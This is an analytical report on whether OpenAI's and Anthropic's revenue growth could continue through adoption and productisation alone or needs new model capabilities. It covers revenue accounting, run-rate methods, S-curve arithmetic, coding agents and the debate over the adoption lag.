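# AI lab revenue growth: does it need new capabilities, or can adoption and better products sustain it?

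## What the question asks and how revenue is counted

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that train and sell access to large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code. OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and builds the GPT models behind it. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and its models are called Claude. Both companies sell monthly subscriptions and also charge businesses by usage, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model takes in and puts out.

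OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $28 million in 2022, and in September 2026 its sales were running at close to $50 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in all of 2023 and almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, concludes that both companies are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster.

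Observers disagree about why AI labs' revenue has grown. Some think customers are still catching up with what existing models can do, so adoption and better products could increase revenue for years. Others argue that each surge in revenue has needed a more capable model and that the next one will too. Still others expect growth to slow whatever drives it.

### The capability freeze

A thought experiment distinguishes these positions. Suppose that all AI models stopped improving today, but the labs kept selling, customers kept adopting and engineers kept building products around existing models. Could the labs' revenue still grow by several hundred percent a year, and for how long?

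You and Bye write that if model progress "flatlined tomorrow", revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, because existing models would keep spreading. This is a modest claim, since growth of 20% or 30% a year would satisfy it, and mature technology giants manage that. They also forecast that if benchmark scores and revenue both rise briskly for another year, and the two labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion, then even a freeze in model progress starting in August 2027 would leave AI on its way to being a trillion-dollar industry. In their view, the answer depends on when the freeze happens, because a more capable model has more uses to spread into.

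The freeze in capabilities has to cover every developer. If one lab stalled while its rivals improved, customers could switch, and its sales could fall even if overall demand for AI did not.

In this report, a capability gain occurs when a new model can do tasks that earlier models could not do reliably or at all. Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology to more users and uses. Productisation means turning a model into something people can readily buy and use, such as an app, a coding agent or an integration with a company's own software. Under these definitions, a model that does the same tasks at half the cost is not a capability gain, so prices could keep falling during a capability freeze, and lower prices might open up uses that were previously too expensive.

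In practice the three are hard to separate, and coding agents are a good example. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software tasks. It reads the existing code, makes changes, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic began selling its own, Claude Code, to the public in mid-2025. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion within six months and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

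A better model may have contributed to this apparent success of productisation. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the time Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.5, in late 2025. A threshold is plausible because errors compound over long jobs. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot repair its own mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time. At 99% a step, it will finish about 82% of the time. A modest improvement in the model can therefore turn an unreliable assistant into a tool worth paying for, with no change to the software around it. Developers and firms then still had to adopt the tool one by one, which is diffusion.

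Researchers can't divide that $2.5 billion among the three causes, because removing any one of them would have eliminated most of it. They have to look for cases in which only one cause changed, such as a better model sold through an unchanged product or a new product built on an old model.

### What several hundred percent a year means

Revenue that grows 300% in a year ends the year at four times its starting level. That is about 12% a month, compounded, with revenue doubling every six months. Growth of 10x a year, or 900%, is about 21% a month, with revenue doubling about every three and a half months.

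Such growth rates can't last indefinitely, so the dispute is over the next few years. In the autumn of 2026 the two labs together were making sales at a rate of roughly $130 billion a year. At 4x annual growth, that would reach $520 billion after one year, about $2.1 trillion after two and more than $8 trillion after three. In a similar calculation by You and Bye, frontier AI growing at 3x a year would match the size of the world economy in about six years, which they don't treat as a reasonable forecast.

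New technologies usually spread along an S-curve. Adoption starts slowly while few people know of the product, speeds up in the middle, and levels off near saturation, the point at which nearly everyone who will adopt the technology has done so. In the simplest mathematical version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − f)

where r is the growth rate at the very start and f is the share of the eventual market that the product has already reached. The percentage growth rate therefore falls from the first day, at first imperceptibly. Take a product that has reached 1% of its eventual market and sets out at a pace of 4x a year. At the end of each of the next five years its share stands at about 4%, 14%, 39%, 72% and 91%. Its annual growth multiples are 3.9x, 3.6x, 2.8x, 1.8x and 1.3x. For two years an observer could hardly tell this curve from limitless exponential growth,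 and by the fourth year growth has more than halved.

A company's revenue can also follow several S-curves, one on top of another. You and Bye read OpenAI's history this way. GPT-3, its 2020 model, was a niche product that earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised annualised revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to about 3x in 2024. Coding agents may have started another curve late in 2025, and You and Bye leave open how many such thresholds lie ahead. If capabilities were frozen, the curves already under way would still run their course. People who think adoption can sustain growth and people who think growth needs new capabilities disagree about whether new products built on frozen models could start new curves.

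### Customers, usage and price

Any lab's revenue breaks down into the same terms:

revenue = paying customers × usage per customer × price per unit of usage

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's estimate that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.56 billion, a rise of 52%. Growth in customers and usage therefore multiplied revenue by about 1.52, and lower prices multiplied it by about 0.97. Together these give the 47% rise. The split is approximate because customers who switch to a more expensive or cheaper model also change the average price.

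The identity doesn't show what causes revenue to grow. A better model can attract new customers, give existing ones more to do and support a higher price, but a good sales team can do much the same with an old model. The identity does show how much customers, usage or price would have to change for either explanation to work. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A customer who moves a workload to a half-price model has to double that workload for OpenAI to earn the same revenue from it.

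Some revenue fits the formula only loosely. A subscriber pays a flat fee, so heavier use lowers the effective price per unit and brings in no extra revenue until the subscriber moves to a more expensive plan. OpenAI also sells advertising in ChatGPT, where the paying customer is the advertiser. In late 2026 it put this revenue at $3 billion a year.

The customer term also means different things at the two companies. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to press reports relayed by PYMNTS. Anthropic depends more on large accounts. Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier.

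### Run rate, recognised revenue, gross and net

Press reports on the labs mix two measures of revenue. Recognised revenue is what a company books in a given period under accounting rules, and it appears in audited accounts. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year, so $1 billion of sales in March becomes a run rate of $12 billion.

Run rate and recognised revenue are nearly equal for a company of steady size but differ widely for one that is growing fast. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but recognised only $4.59 billion in revenue that year, according to You and Bye. Both figures can be right because the company was far smaller in January than in December. Comparing one lab's run rate with another's recognised revenue therefore distorts their relative size, and comparing one year's recognised revenue with the next year's run rate overstates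 growth.

The labs also calculate their run rates differently. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, quotes a Reuters Breakingviews column that cites an unnamed person on Anthropic's formula. The company takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplies by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income. If one customer spent a one-off $100 million on usage in those 28 days, the run rate would rise by $1.3 billion. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026), who notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies may extrapolate such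 figures from a quarter, a month or even one day.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count some sales through cloud providers differently. Customers of providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy access to AI models on their existing cloud accounts. If a customer pays $100 for Claude this way and the provider keeps $30, Anthropic books the whole $100 as revenue and lists the $30 as an expense, which accountants call gross reporting. On certain partner sales, OpenAI would book only the $70 it receives, which is net reporting. Both methods give the same profit and comply with American accounting rules. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills 2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna attributes the difference to how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer.

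Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives enough of Anthropic's prospectus to roughly estimate how much this difference in counting matters. Cloud providers brought in 48% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion out of $16.29 billion. Fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a very small amount a year earlier. Subtracting that increase leaves about $13.6 billion, a sixth less than Anthropic reported. If the same proportion held in September, its run rate of $71 billion would be about $59 billion on OpenAI's method.

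Restating OpenAI's sales on Anthropic's method caused public confusion. In late September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later she corrected the figure to $50 billion and explained that the $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales on Anthropic's method, because investors wanted comparable figures. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* also describes a simpler mistake, in which investors started from an estimate of $40 billion for August and added the 70% growth that OpenAI later told them about. If Mills's account is right, the two labs were almost level in September on a gross basis, with OpenAI at about $70 billion and Anthropic at about $71 billion, but if investors simply misapplied a percentage, the $70 billion figure doesn't measure OpenAI's revenue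 on either method.

The accounting difference mainly affects which lab appears larger. It has also inflated Anthropic's growth by about a sixth, because cloud providers' share of its revenue has risen from only 11% in 2023, but that effect is small compared with a several-hundredfold increase in revenue.

### The record so far

Anthropic's figures are now the firmer of the two sets. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a stock-market listing, on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later to add the third quarter. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the annual and half-year revenue from the filing, and Financial Express gives the second and third quarters. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year figure gives the first. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*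 (2026) gives the run rates for September and October, also from the filing. Anthropic (2025), a funding announcement, put the company's run rate at about $1 billion at the start of 2025.

OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts. Its run rate for the end of 2023 comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), which uses executives' statements and press reports and grades each by its credibility. The run rates for 2024 and 2025 and the revenue for the second quarter of 2026 come from Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*. The third-quarter revenue comes from one unnamed person cited by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The September run rate is better supported, because OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said on the record in November that it was close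 to $50 billion at the end of the quarter. For 2025 as a whole, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports only that OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, which implies a little under $14 billion for OpenAI.

| Period | Anthropic: recognised revenue | Anthropic: run rate | OpenAI: recognised revenue | OpenAI: run rate | Combined run rate, from You and Bye |
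|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41M | – | – | $2B at year end | $2.1B at year end |
| 2024 | $386M | about $1B at year end | – | $6B | $6.5B at year end (3.1x in the year) |
| 2025 | $4.59B | $9B at year end | under $14B † | $20B at year end | $30B at year end (4.7x in the year) |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73B | – | – | – | about $55B † |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56B | over $47B in May | $6.7B † | – | – |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96B | $65B † in July; $71B in September | $10B † | over $40B † in August; close to $50B in September | $105B † in August (7.5x annualised) |
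| October and November 2026 | – | $81B in October | – | about $50B † in November | – |

† Rests on unnamed sources, investor documents or press estimates.

The combined totals add Anthropic's gross sales to OpenAI's net sales. You and Bye warn that the dates behind the totals are uncertain, so the totals do not always equal the sum of the neighbouring cells.

Anthropic's recognised revenue multiplied by 9.4 in 2024 and by 11.9 in 2025. OpenAI's growth has been steadier. Epoch AI fitted curves to OpenAI's reported run rates and found that growth slowed from 13.8x a year before the end of 2023 to 3.2x a year from then until August 2025, with a 90% range of 3.0x to 3.4x for the later rate.

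The third quarter of 2026 looked like a slowdown for Anthropic. Revenue grew 47%, down from 144% in the second quarter, and the dollar increase shrank from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the investment newsletter *Anthropic, First Read*, calls it the first quarter in which the company added fewer dollars than in the one before. But 47% in three months is still very fast. Four such quarters would multiply revenue by about 4.6, which is growth of more than 300% in a year. The second quarter's pace, kept up for a year, would have multiplied it by about 36. OpenAI's revenue also grew by nearly half in the third quarter, on the unnamed source's figures, and at that pace it would grow almost fivefold in a year.

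Quarterly totals lag, however, because much of the rise from one quarter to the next reflects growth during the earlier one. Run rates have been more uneven. Anthropic's went from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September, a 9% gain in two months, which compounds to only 1.7x a year. It then rose by $10 billion in October alone, a pace that compounds to nearly 5x a year. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources.

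You and Bye had already noted in August that growth might be slowing during 2026. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months of the year, then took about four months to double again. If OpenAI's October figure was also about $50 billion, the two labs' combined run rate was about $131 billion at the end of that month, a quarter more than You and Bye's August total. At that pace, the run rate would grow in a year to roughly 2.5 times its size, an increase of 150%. That is the lowest combined pace since the start of 2024, though the calculation covers a single autumn and relies on unnamed sources for OpenAI's figure.

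## The case that adoption and better products are enough

The argument starts from the gap between what AI models can do today and what customers use them for, which OpenAI calls the capability overhang. If the gap is wide enough, firms and consumers could multiply their spending on AI by using more of what the models can already do, even if the models never improved again.

In mid-2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Stripe co-founder John Collison on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that there was "a huge overhang" in every area, and that there was huge potential in banking and insurance "even if the models stopped getting better". He attributed slow adoption to the settled habits of large companies. Changing how a firm with 100,000 employees works takes time, even when its chief executive understands the technology. As an example of what was already possible, he said that writing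 up a clinical trial at the drug maker Novo Nordisk normally took about nine weeks, whereas Claude could produce the report in five minutes and a person then needed a few days to check it.

OpenAI built its plans for 2026 on the same idea. Fidji Simo, its head of products, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that the leader in AI would be whoever turned research into useful products. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already argued that users rather than models were the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*.

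OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports large gaps in how much people use its models. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while it works through a problem before answering) as the median user. OpenAI employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical Plus user. Among people who used a paid company account at least monthly, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried a reasoning model.

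These figures show that people use ChatGPT very differently, but light users may not be missing anything. The median user may have fewer hard questions. OpenAI has more direct evidence from GDPval, its test of 1,320 tasks drawn from 44 occupations. OpenAI says the best models completed about 70% of the tasks to the standard of an industry expert. However, each task comes with the instructions and files needed to do it, and office work often doesn't.

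The potential market is large. Anthropic's prospectus values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The two labs' combined run rate of about $130 billion is about 0.3% of that. That leaves room for the continued growth You and Bye expect during a capability freeze, although they expect diffusion to slow considerably after a few years.

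None of these people claims that adoption alone will keep revenue growing at its recent pace. Simo promised better models in the same post. Amodei told Collison that good products and sales "clean the window" so that the model's light can shine through. Testing adoption by itself means considering their claims about the overhang without the improvements they also expect.

### How adoption turns into revenue

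In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described what slows adoption inside large companies. Before developers can use Claude Code, the legal department has to approve it, security and compliance staff have to review it, and someone has to set up accounts. Executives also have to justify a budget, perhaps $50 million, and explain the plan to the managers below them. Startups can skip most of this, and Amodei said they adopt a new product many months before a large food distributor does. The distributor's spending is only delayed, so it would still arrive if capabilities stopped improving. But each firm goes through approval only once for a given product.

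After approval, a pilot can spread through the company. *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's account of Anthropic's prospectus, describes a typical path in which a firm first connects its own software to Claude, then gives Claude Code to its engineers, then offers Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to everyone else. More than half of the customers that spend at least $100,000 a year now use both the developer platform and Anthropic's own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

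More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, already spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. That leaves fewer large American firms to win, but $100,000 is a tiny sum for companies that size. Employees who use Claude but not Claude Code cost their companies less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. At up to about $1,500 a month each, six of these users could take a company past $100,000 a year.

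Connecting a model to a firm's data lets it do more. With access to a retailer's order records, for example, a chatbot can find an angry customer's missing parcel and arrange the refund, rather than only suggest how to phrase a reply. Simo's plan for 2026 relied heavily on such connections to company documents and systems. *There's a ‘mismatch’ between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in January other finance chiefs told Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, that deployment depended on return on investment, clean data and simpler systems. Cleaning up the data is slow, and customers do much of the work.

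Employees also have to learn what to hand over to AI, which OpenAI describes as a move from asking questions to delegating work. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports a company study of people on individual ChatGPT plans. Six months after signing up, they sent about 50% more messages a day than in their first month and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI released new models during 2026, so experience may not explain the whole increase.

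Because subscribers pay a flat fee, a Plus user who catches up with the heaviest users brings in no more money and costs OpenAI more to serve. A business that pays by the token pays more as its usage grows, if prices hold. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage charges, according to 华尔街见闻. The overhang OpenAI measured among its subscribers is therefore a weaker source of revenue than a similar overhang among Anthropic's business customers.

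Lower prices can encourage use as well. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, gave Tom Lauricella an example in *How Anthropic makes money*. The number of tokens handled by Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites, rose 59% in July 2026 while the average price per token fell 13.6%, so spending rose 37%. The lower price can't explain all of the extra use, but the example shows that revenue can grow while prices fall.

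Anthropic's Applied AI team also helps companies build Claude into their existing systems. Ode with Anthropic, a new venture with the investment firm Blackstone and others, places engineers inside client companies to build custom tools. Both efforts target the slowest steps in adoption, but they can expand only as fast as Anthropic and its partners can find engineers.

New sales channels can bring in customers faster. A firm that buys Claude through its existing cloud provider doesn't have to take on a new supplier. Cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 32% in 2024 to 47% in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻. Given the company's annual revenue, those shares imply that marketplace sales grew about 17-fold in 2025, while all other sales grew about ninefold. The share barely rose in the first half of 2026, so marketplace sales were no longer growing much faster than other sales.

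Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who never pay for ChatGPT. According to the technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), it can also pay for giving free users the newest and most expensive models, which OpenAI hopes will lead them to use ChatGPT more. But advertising makes up only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue run rate. If advertising revenue tripled in a year and nothing else changed, total revenue would rise by about 12%.

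### ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the best-known case of a product that made an existing technology popular. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, but mainly to developers who built software with it. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, let anyone type questions into a free web page. It used a model from the GPT-3.5 series. Developers could already pay for access to other models in that series, though OpenAI had trained this one specifically for conversation.

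OpenAI's monthly revenue rose 36-fold, from an average of about $2.3 million in 2022 to about $83 million when its run rate reached $1 billion in 2023.

The product brought in the users. The model alone had been on sale without attracting nearly as much interest. Why people paid is less clear. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023, and for about six weeks subscribers were paying mainly for faster and more reliable access to a model that others used for free. In March it released GPT-4, which only paying subscribers could use in ChatGPT, so they were then also paying for a better model. Six weeks is too short to show how far subscriptions would have grown without GPT-4.

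The following year is better evidence for the adoption argument. OpenAI's run rate tripled in 2024, and for most of that year its main products ran on GPT-4 and improved versions of it. If those versions count as refinements rather than new capabilities, adoption can explain most of the tripling. But the run rate had grown more than tenfold in 2023, and growth slowed before most people in the world had used ChatGPT.

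### Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*) and opened it to general use a few months later. Developers could already ask Claude for code in a chat window or use it through other companies' coding tools, such as Cursor. Claude Code let the model do the coding itself, in the developer's own files.

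Amodei told Patel that large enterprises were buying Claude Code much faster than they had bought access to the models alone, and that many were shortening their usual procurement process to do so. This supports the case for products, because Anthropic was selling Claude to the same kind of buyer in a more convenient form. However, Amodei was describing his own company's product, and the models had also improved in the meantime.

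Anthropic kept improving its models, releasing Claude 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Code took about six months to reach a run rate of $1 billion. It then added another $1.5 billion in about three months, between November and February, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile by the investment firm InterCapital. The faster increase came after Opus 4.5, which fits the idea that better models made coding agents reliable enough to pay for. It also fits an ordinary S-curve, in which dollar increases grow through the early stages.

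Claude Code's sales explain only part of Anthropic's surge in early 2026. The company's total run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth*. Even if Claude Code's run rate had doubled again by March, to $5 billion, it would have grown by $4 billion since November, and so contributed at most $4 billion of the company's $10 billion increase. Most of the increase came from customers who bought Claude in other ways, many of them probably to run agents that they or other companies had built. Some of Claude Code's revenue also replaced sales that Anthropic would have made through tools such as Cursor.

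Anthropic then tried to repeat the success outside programming. In January 2026 it released a preview of Cowork, which can read files, operate applications and carry out multi-step office tasks. Anthropic says people adopted it faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage. This gives some support to the view that new products can keep opening markets, although Cowork started with a stronger model and a much larger customer base. Cowork has yet to bring in spending per person comparable to Claude Code's. The $75-a-month ceiling for company users without Claude Code dates from the third quarter of 2026, well after Cowork's release.

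### Whether the gap is really a lag

The adoption argument assumes that customers are slow to use models that could already do the work. Patel suspects that people often blame slow adoption when the problem is that the model isn't good enough. He argues that an AI should be easier to take on than a person, because it can read a company's files and messages in minutes and the company can make as many copies as it needs. Hiring people is slow and risky, yet employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel thinks firms would quickly adopt models that could do the same work.

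He said that when he asks a model to choose the best clips from a transcript of his podcast, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't teach it to improve over months as he could an employee. He still hires people for the task. A better app might help the model remember his preferences, but the problem may be a limit of the model itself.

Amodei replied that the lag is real because different firms adopt the same product at different speeds. Claude Code is equally capable at a startup and at a large company, so if one adopts it many months after the other, the companies must be the cause. So some of the gap is lag, but it's unclear how much, because even the fastest adopters may be held back by what the model can't do.

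Evans has another explanation. He thinks OpenAI talks about a gap to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that many people want enough to use and pay for regularly. Some companies have also been disappointed. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that 40% of the nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consultancy Bain said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Companies that save little have less reason to spend more. But a company that has only begun to reorganise its work would also report small savings, so the survey fits both explanations.

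Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Claude usage by Anthropic's staff, at the prices Anthropic charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Since April it has exceeded the company's monthly payroll, excluding stock awards. Anthropic's staff face few of the obstacles that slow adoption at other firms, so if those obstacles were the main limit on use, their usage should have nearly levelled off by early 2026. The increase can't have come mainly from legal reviews and procurement. Better models probably contributed, as did better ways of running many agents at once, which count as product improvements. The increase also shows how much a company might use AI if it adopted it fully, although few firms have as much software to write, and Anthropic doesn't pay list price.

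### How fast a lag can close

Suppose the whole gap is due to lag, and today's models could eventually support 20 times the labs' current revenue. That would be about $2.6 trillion a year, or $1.3 billion from each of the world's 2,000 largest companies if they paid for all of it. A long lag would mean that most of this growth is still to come, but it would also spread the growth over more years and so limit it in any one year.

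The logistic curve makes the trade-off exact. Each year, the ratio of revenue already won to revenue still to come grows by the same factor. Going from 10% to 90% of the eventual total changes that ratio from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. If this takes T years, the yearly factor is

81^(1/T)

and revenue can never grow faster than that. Growth of 4x a year therefore requires customers to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual spending in less than about 3.2 years. A larger eventual market doesn't relax this limit. It only allows revenue to grow near the limit for longer. The table shows how revenue would multiply each year if the labs had so far reached 5% of the eventual total.

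| Years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual revenue | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4x | 2.5x | 1.2x |
| 3 | 3.7x | 2.7x | 1.6x |
| 5 | 2.2x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 10 | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.5x |

Only the two shorter lags produce growth of several hundred percent, and only in the first year, even though the labs start with 95% of the market still to win. A ten-year lag produces steady growth of about 50% a year, which is excellent for a large company but far below the labs' recent growth. If adoption alone had caused the two labs' combined growth of 4.7x in 2025, the lag would have to be less than three years.

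Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but he told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after far more powerful AI arrives, and that he could stretch this to five. In the table, a two-year lag gives 6.4x in the first year, while a five-year lag gives 2.2x.

New products could raise these figures by shortening the lag, as Claude Code seems to have done, or by enlarging the eventual market. To sustain growth of several hundred percent a year on frozen models, the labs would have to keep finding products that do either on a large scale.

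The lag also differs between customers. Amodei thinks programmers adopted AI first because they work close to the people who build it and like trying new tools. If so, growth from fast adopters will run out first, and the remaining customers will increasingly be slow ones, such as banks and insurers. Suppose half of the eventual market has a two-year lag and the other half a ten-year lag, and the labs have reached 5% of each. Revenue would multiply by about 4 in the first year, 2.3 in the second and 1.2 in the third. In the fourth year it would grow by only 8%, with well over a third of the market not yet reached.

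## The case that new capabilities are required

Adoption can raise revenue only until the market is full. If the labs have reached 5% of what customers would eventually spend on today's models, adoption can multiply their revenue by 20 at most. Revenue growing 4x a year would reach that limit in about two years and two months, and revenue growing 10x a year would reach it in 16 months. Underestimating the market makes little difference, because even if it were five times larger, growth of 4x a year could last only 14 months longer.

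After that, revenue can grow no faster than the market. Lower prices and better products can enlarge the market, but to sustain revenue growth of several hundred percent a year, they would have to enlarge it by that much every year. People who think the labs need new capabilities doubt that anything except newly possible tasks could do this.

### Successive S-curves

You and Bye read OpenAI's history as a series of S-curves, each beginning at a "critical threshold" where models became good enough for a new kind of use. Progress could keep enlarging the market in the same way. They suggest that the next curve, after chatbots and coding agents, might come from models that can undertake large projects, or from models that can automate office work in general.

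An invented example shows how new markets could sustain growth. Suppose chatbots can eventually earn $10 billion a year, coding agents $100 billion and general office work $1 trillion. Coding agents arrive two years after chatbots, and office-work products two years after that. Each product starts with 1% of its market and takes two years to grow from 10% to 90% of it. The table shows the factor by which total revenue grows each year.

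| Year | Chatbots only | Chatbots and coding agents | Chatbots, coding agents and office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3x | 8.3x | 8.3x |
| 2 | 5.4x | 6.6x | 6.6x |
| 3 | 2.0x | 3.1x | 3.1x |
| 4 | 1.1x | 3.2x | 3.8x |
| 5 | 1.0x | 1.8x | 2.8x |
| 6 | 1.0x | 1.1x | 3.1x |

Revenue from chatbots alone nearly stops growing by the fourth year. Adding coding agents extends rapid growth by about two years. Adding office work as well keeps revenue growing at about 3x a year, because each market is ten times the size of the last and arrives two years later. Tenfold growth in two years is 3.2x a year. If office work were worth only as much as coding, growth would fall to 1.9x in the fifth year and 1.4x in the sixth. To sustain rapid growth, the labs would therefore need each new market to be larger than the last.

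This account is easy to fit to the past, because an analyst who can choose the number, size and timing of the curves can reproduce almost any revenue history. Testing it requires identifying the thresholds without looking at revenue, ideally before sales move.

You and Bye also leave open whether each level of capability creates its own curve. Frontier AI as a whole might saturate, in which case new models would mostly replace old ones in the same jobs. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, but this can't settle the question, because a customer who moves an existing job to a newer model hasn't found a new use for AI.

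### What a threshold is

A threshold is the level of ability at which giving a task to a model becomes worthwhile. Because errors compound over the steps of a task, small gains in reliability can move a model past the threshold. A model that is 90% reliable at each step completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time. At 99% reliability per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

Suppose the task takes a worker an hour by hand. Giving it to the model takes 25 minutes, to write the instructions and check the result, and if the model fails, the worker still has to do the whole job. On average the worker saves

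60 × (chance of success) − 25 minutes

If the model has a 35% chance of success, the worker loses four minutes by using it. At 90%, the worker saves 29 minutes. The worker breaks even at 42%, which requires just under 92% reliability on each step. A model that improved from 85% to 91% reliability per step would therefore still be worth nothing for this task, but a slightly better one would start to sell.

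Better reliability also makes longer tasks worth delegating. If instructions and checking always take the same proportion of the time, a model that is 90% reliable at each step is worth using for tasks of up to eight steps. At 99% the limit is 87 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 875. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the longest worthwhile task about ten times longer, which is one way AI use could expand from short coding jobs to large projects.

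In real tasks, agents can detect and correct some of their mistakes, and a model that misinterprets the goal may fail at several steps as a result. The success rate a firm requires also depends on how much harm an error would do, so it will accept a lower rate for drafting emails than for paying suppliers.

Computer use, in which a model operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, may be a case where deployment depends on better capabilities. Amodei, quoting from memory, told Patel in February 2026 that models' scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter. He still counted computer use among the things blocking deployment, and said it had to "pass a point of reliability".

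### Patel's argument against diffusion

Two months before that interview, Patel (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that it was "cope", a comforting excuse, to blame AI's limited value outside coding on the time new technologies take to spread.

Patel bases his argument on a comparison with hiring, which he later put to Amodei. He concludes that if firms could buy an AI as able as an employee, they would adopt it faster than they hire people and spend trillions of dollars a year on tokens. They spend far less, so in his view the models must not be that capable.

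He also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who pointed out that skilled and experienced immigrants start working in a new economy immediately. The economy doesn't have to reorganise itself around them first.

According to Patel, the models can't learn on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks this missed the point, because nobody will build a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. Human workers are valuable because they learn such things from experience and feedback.

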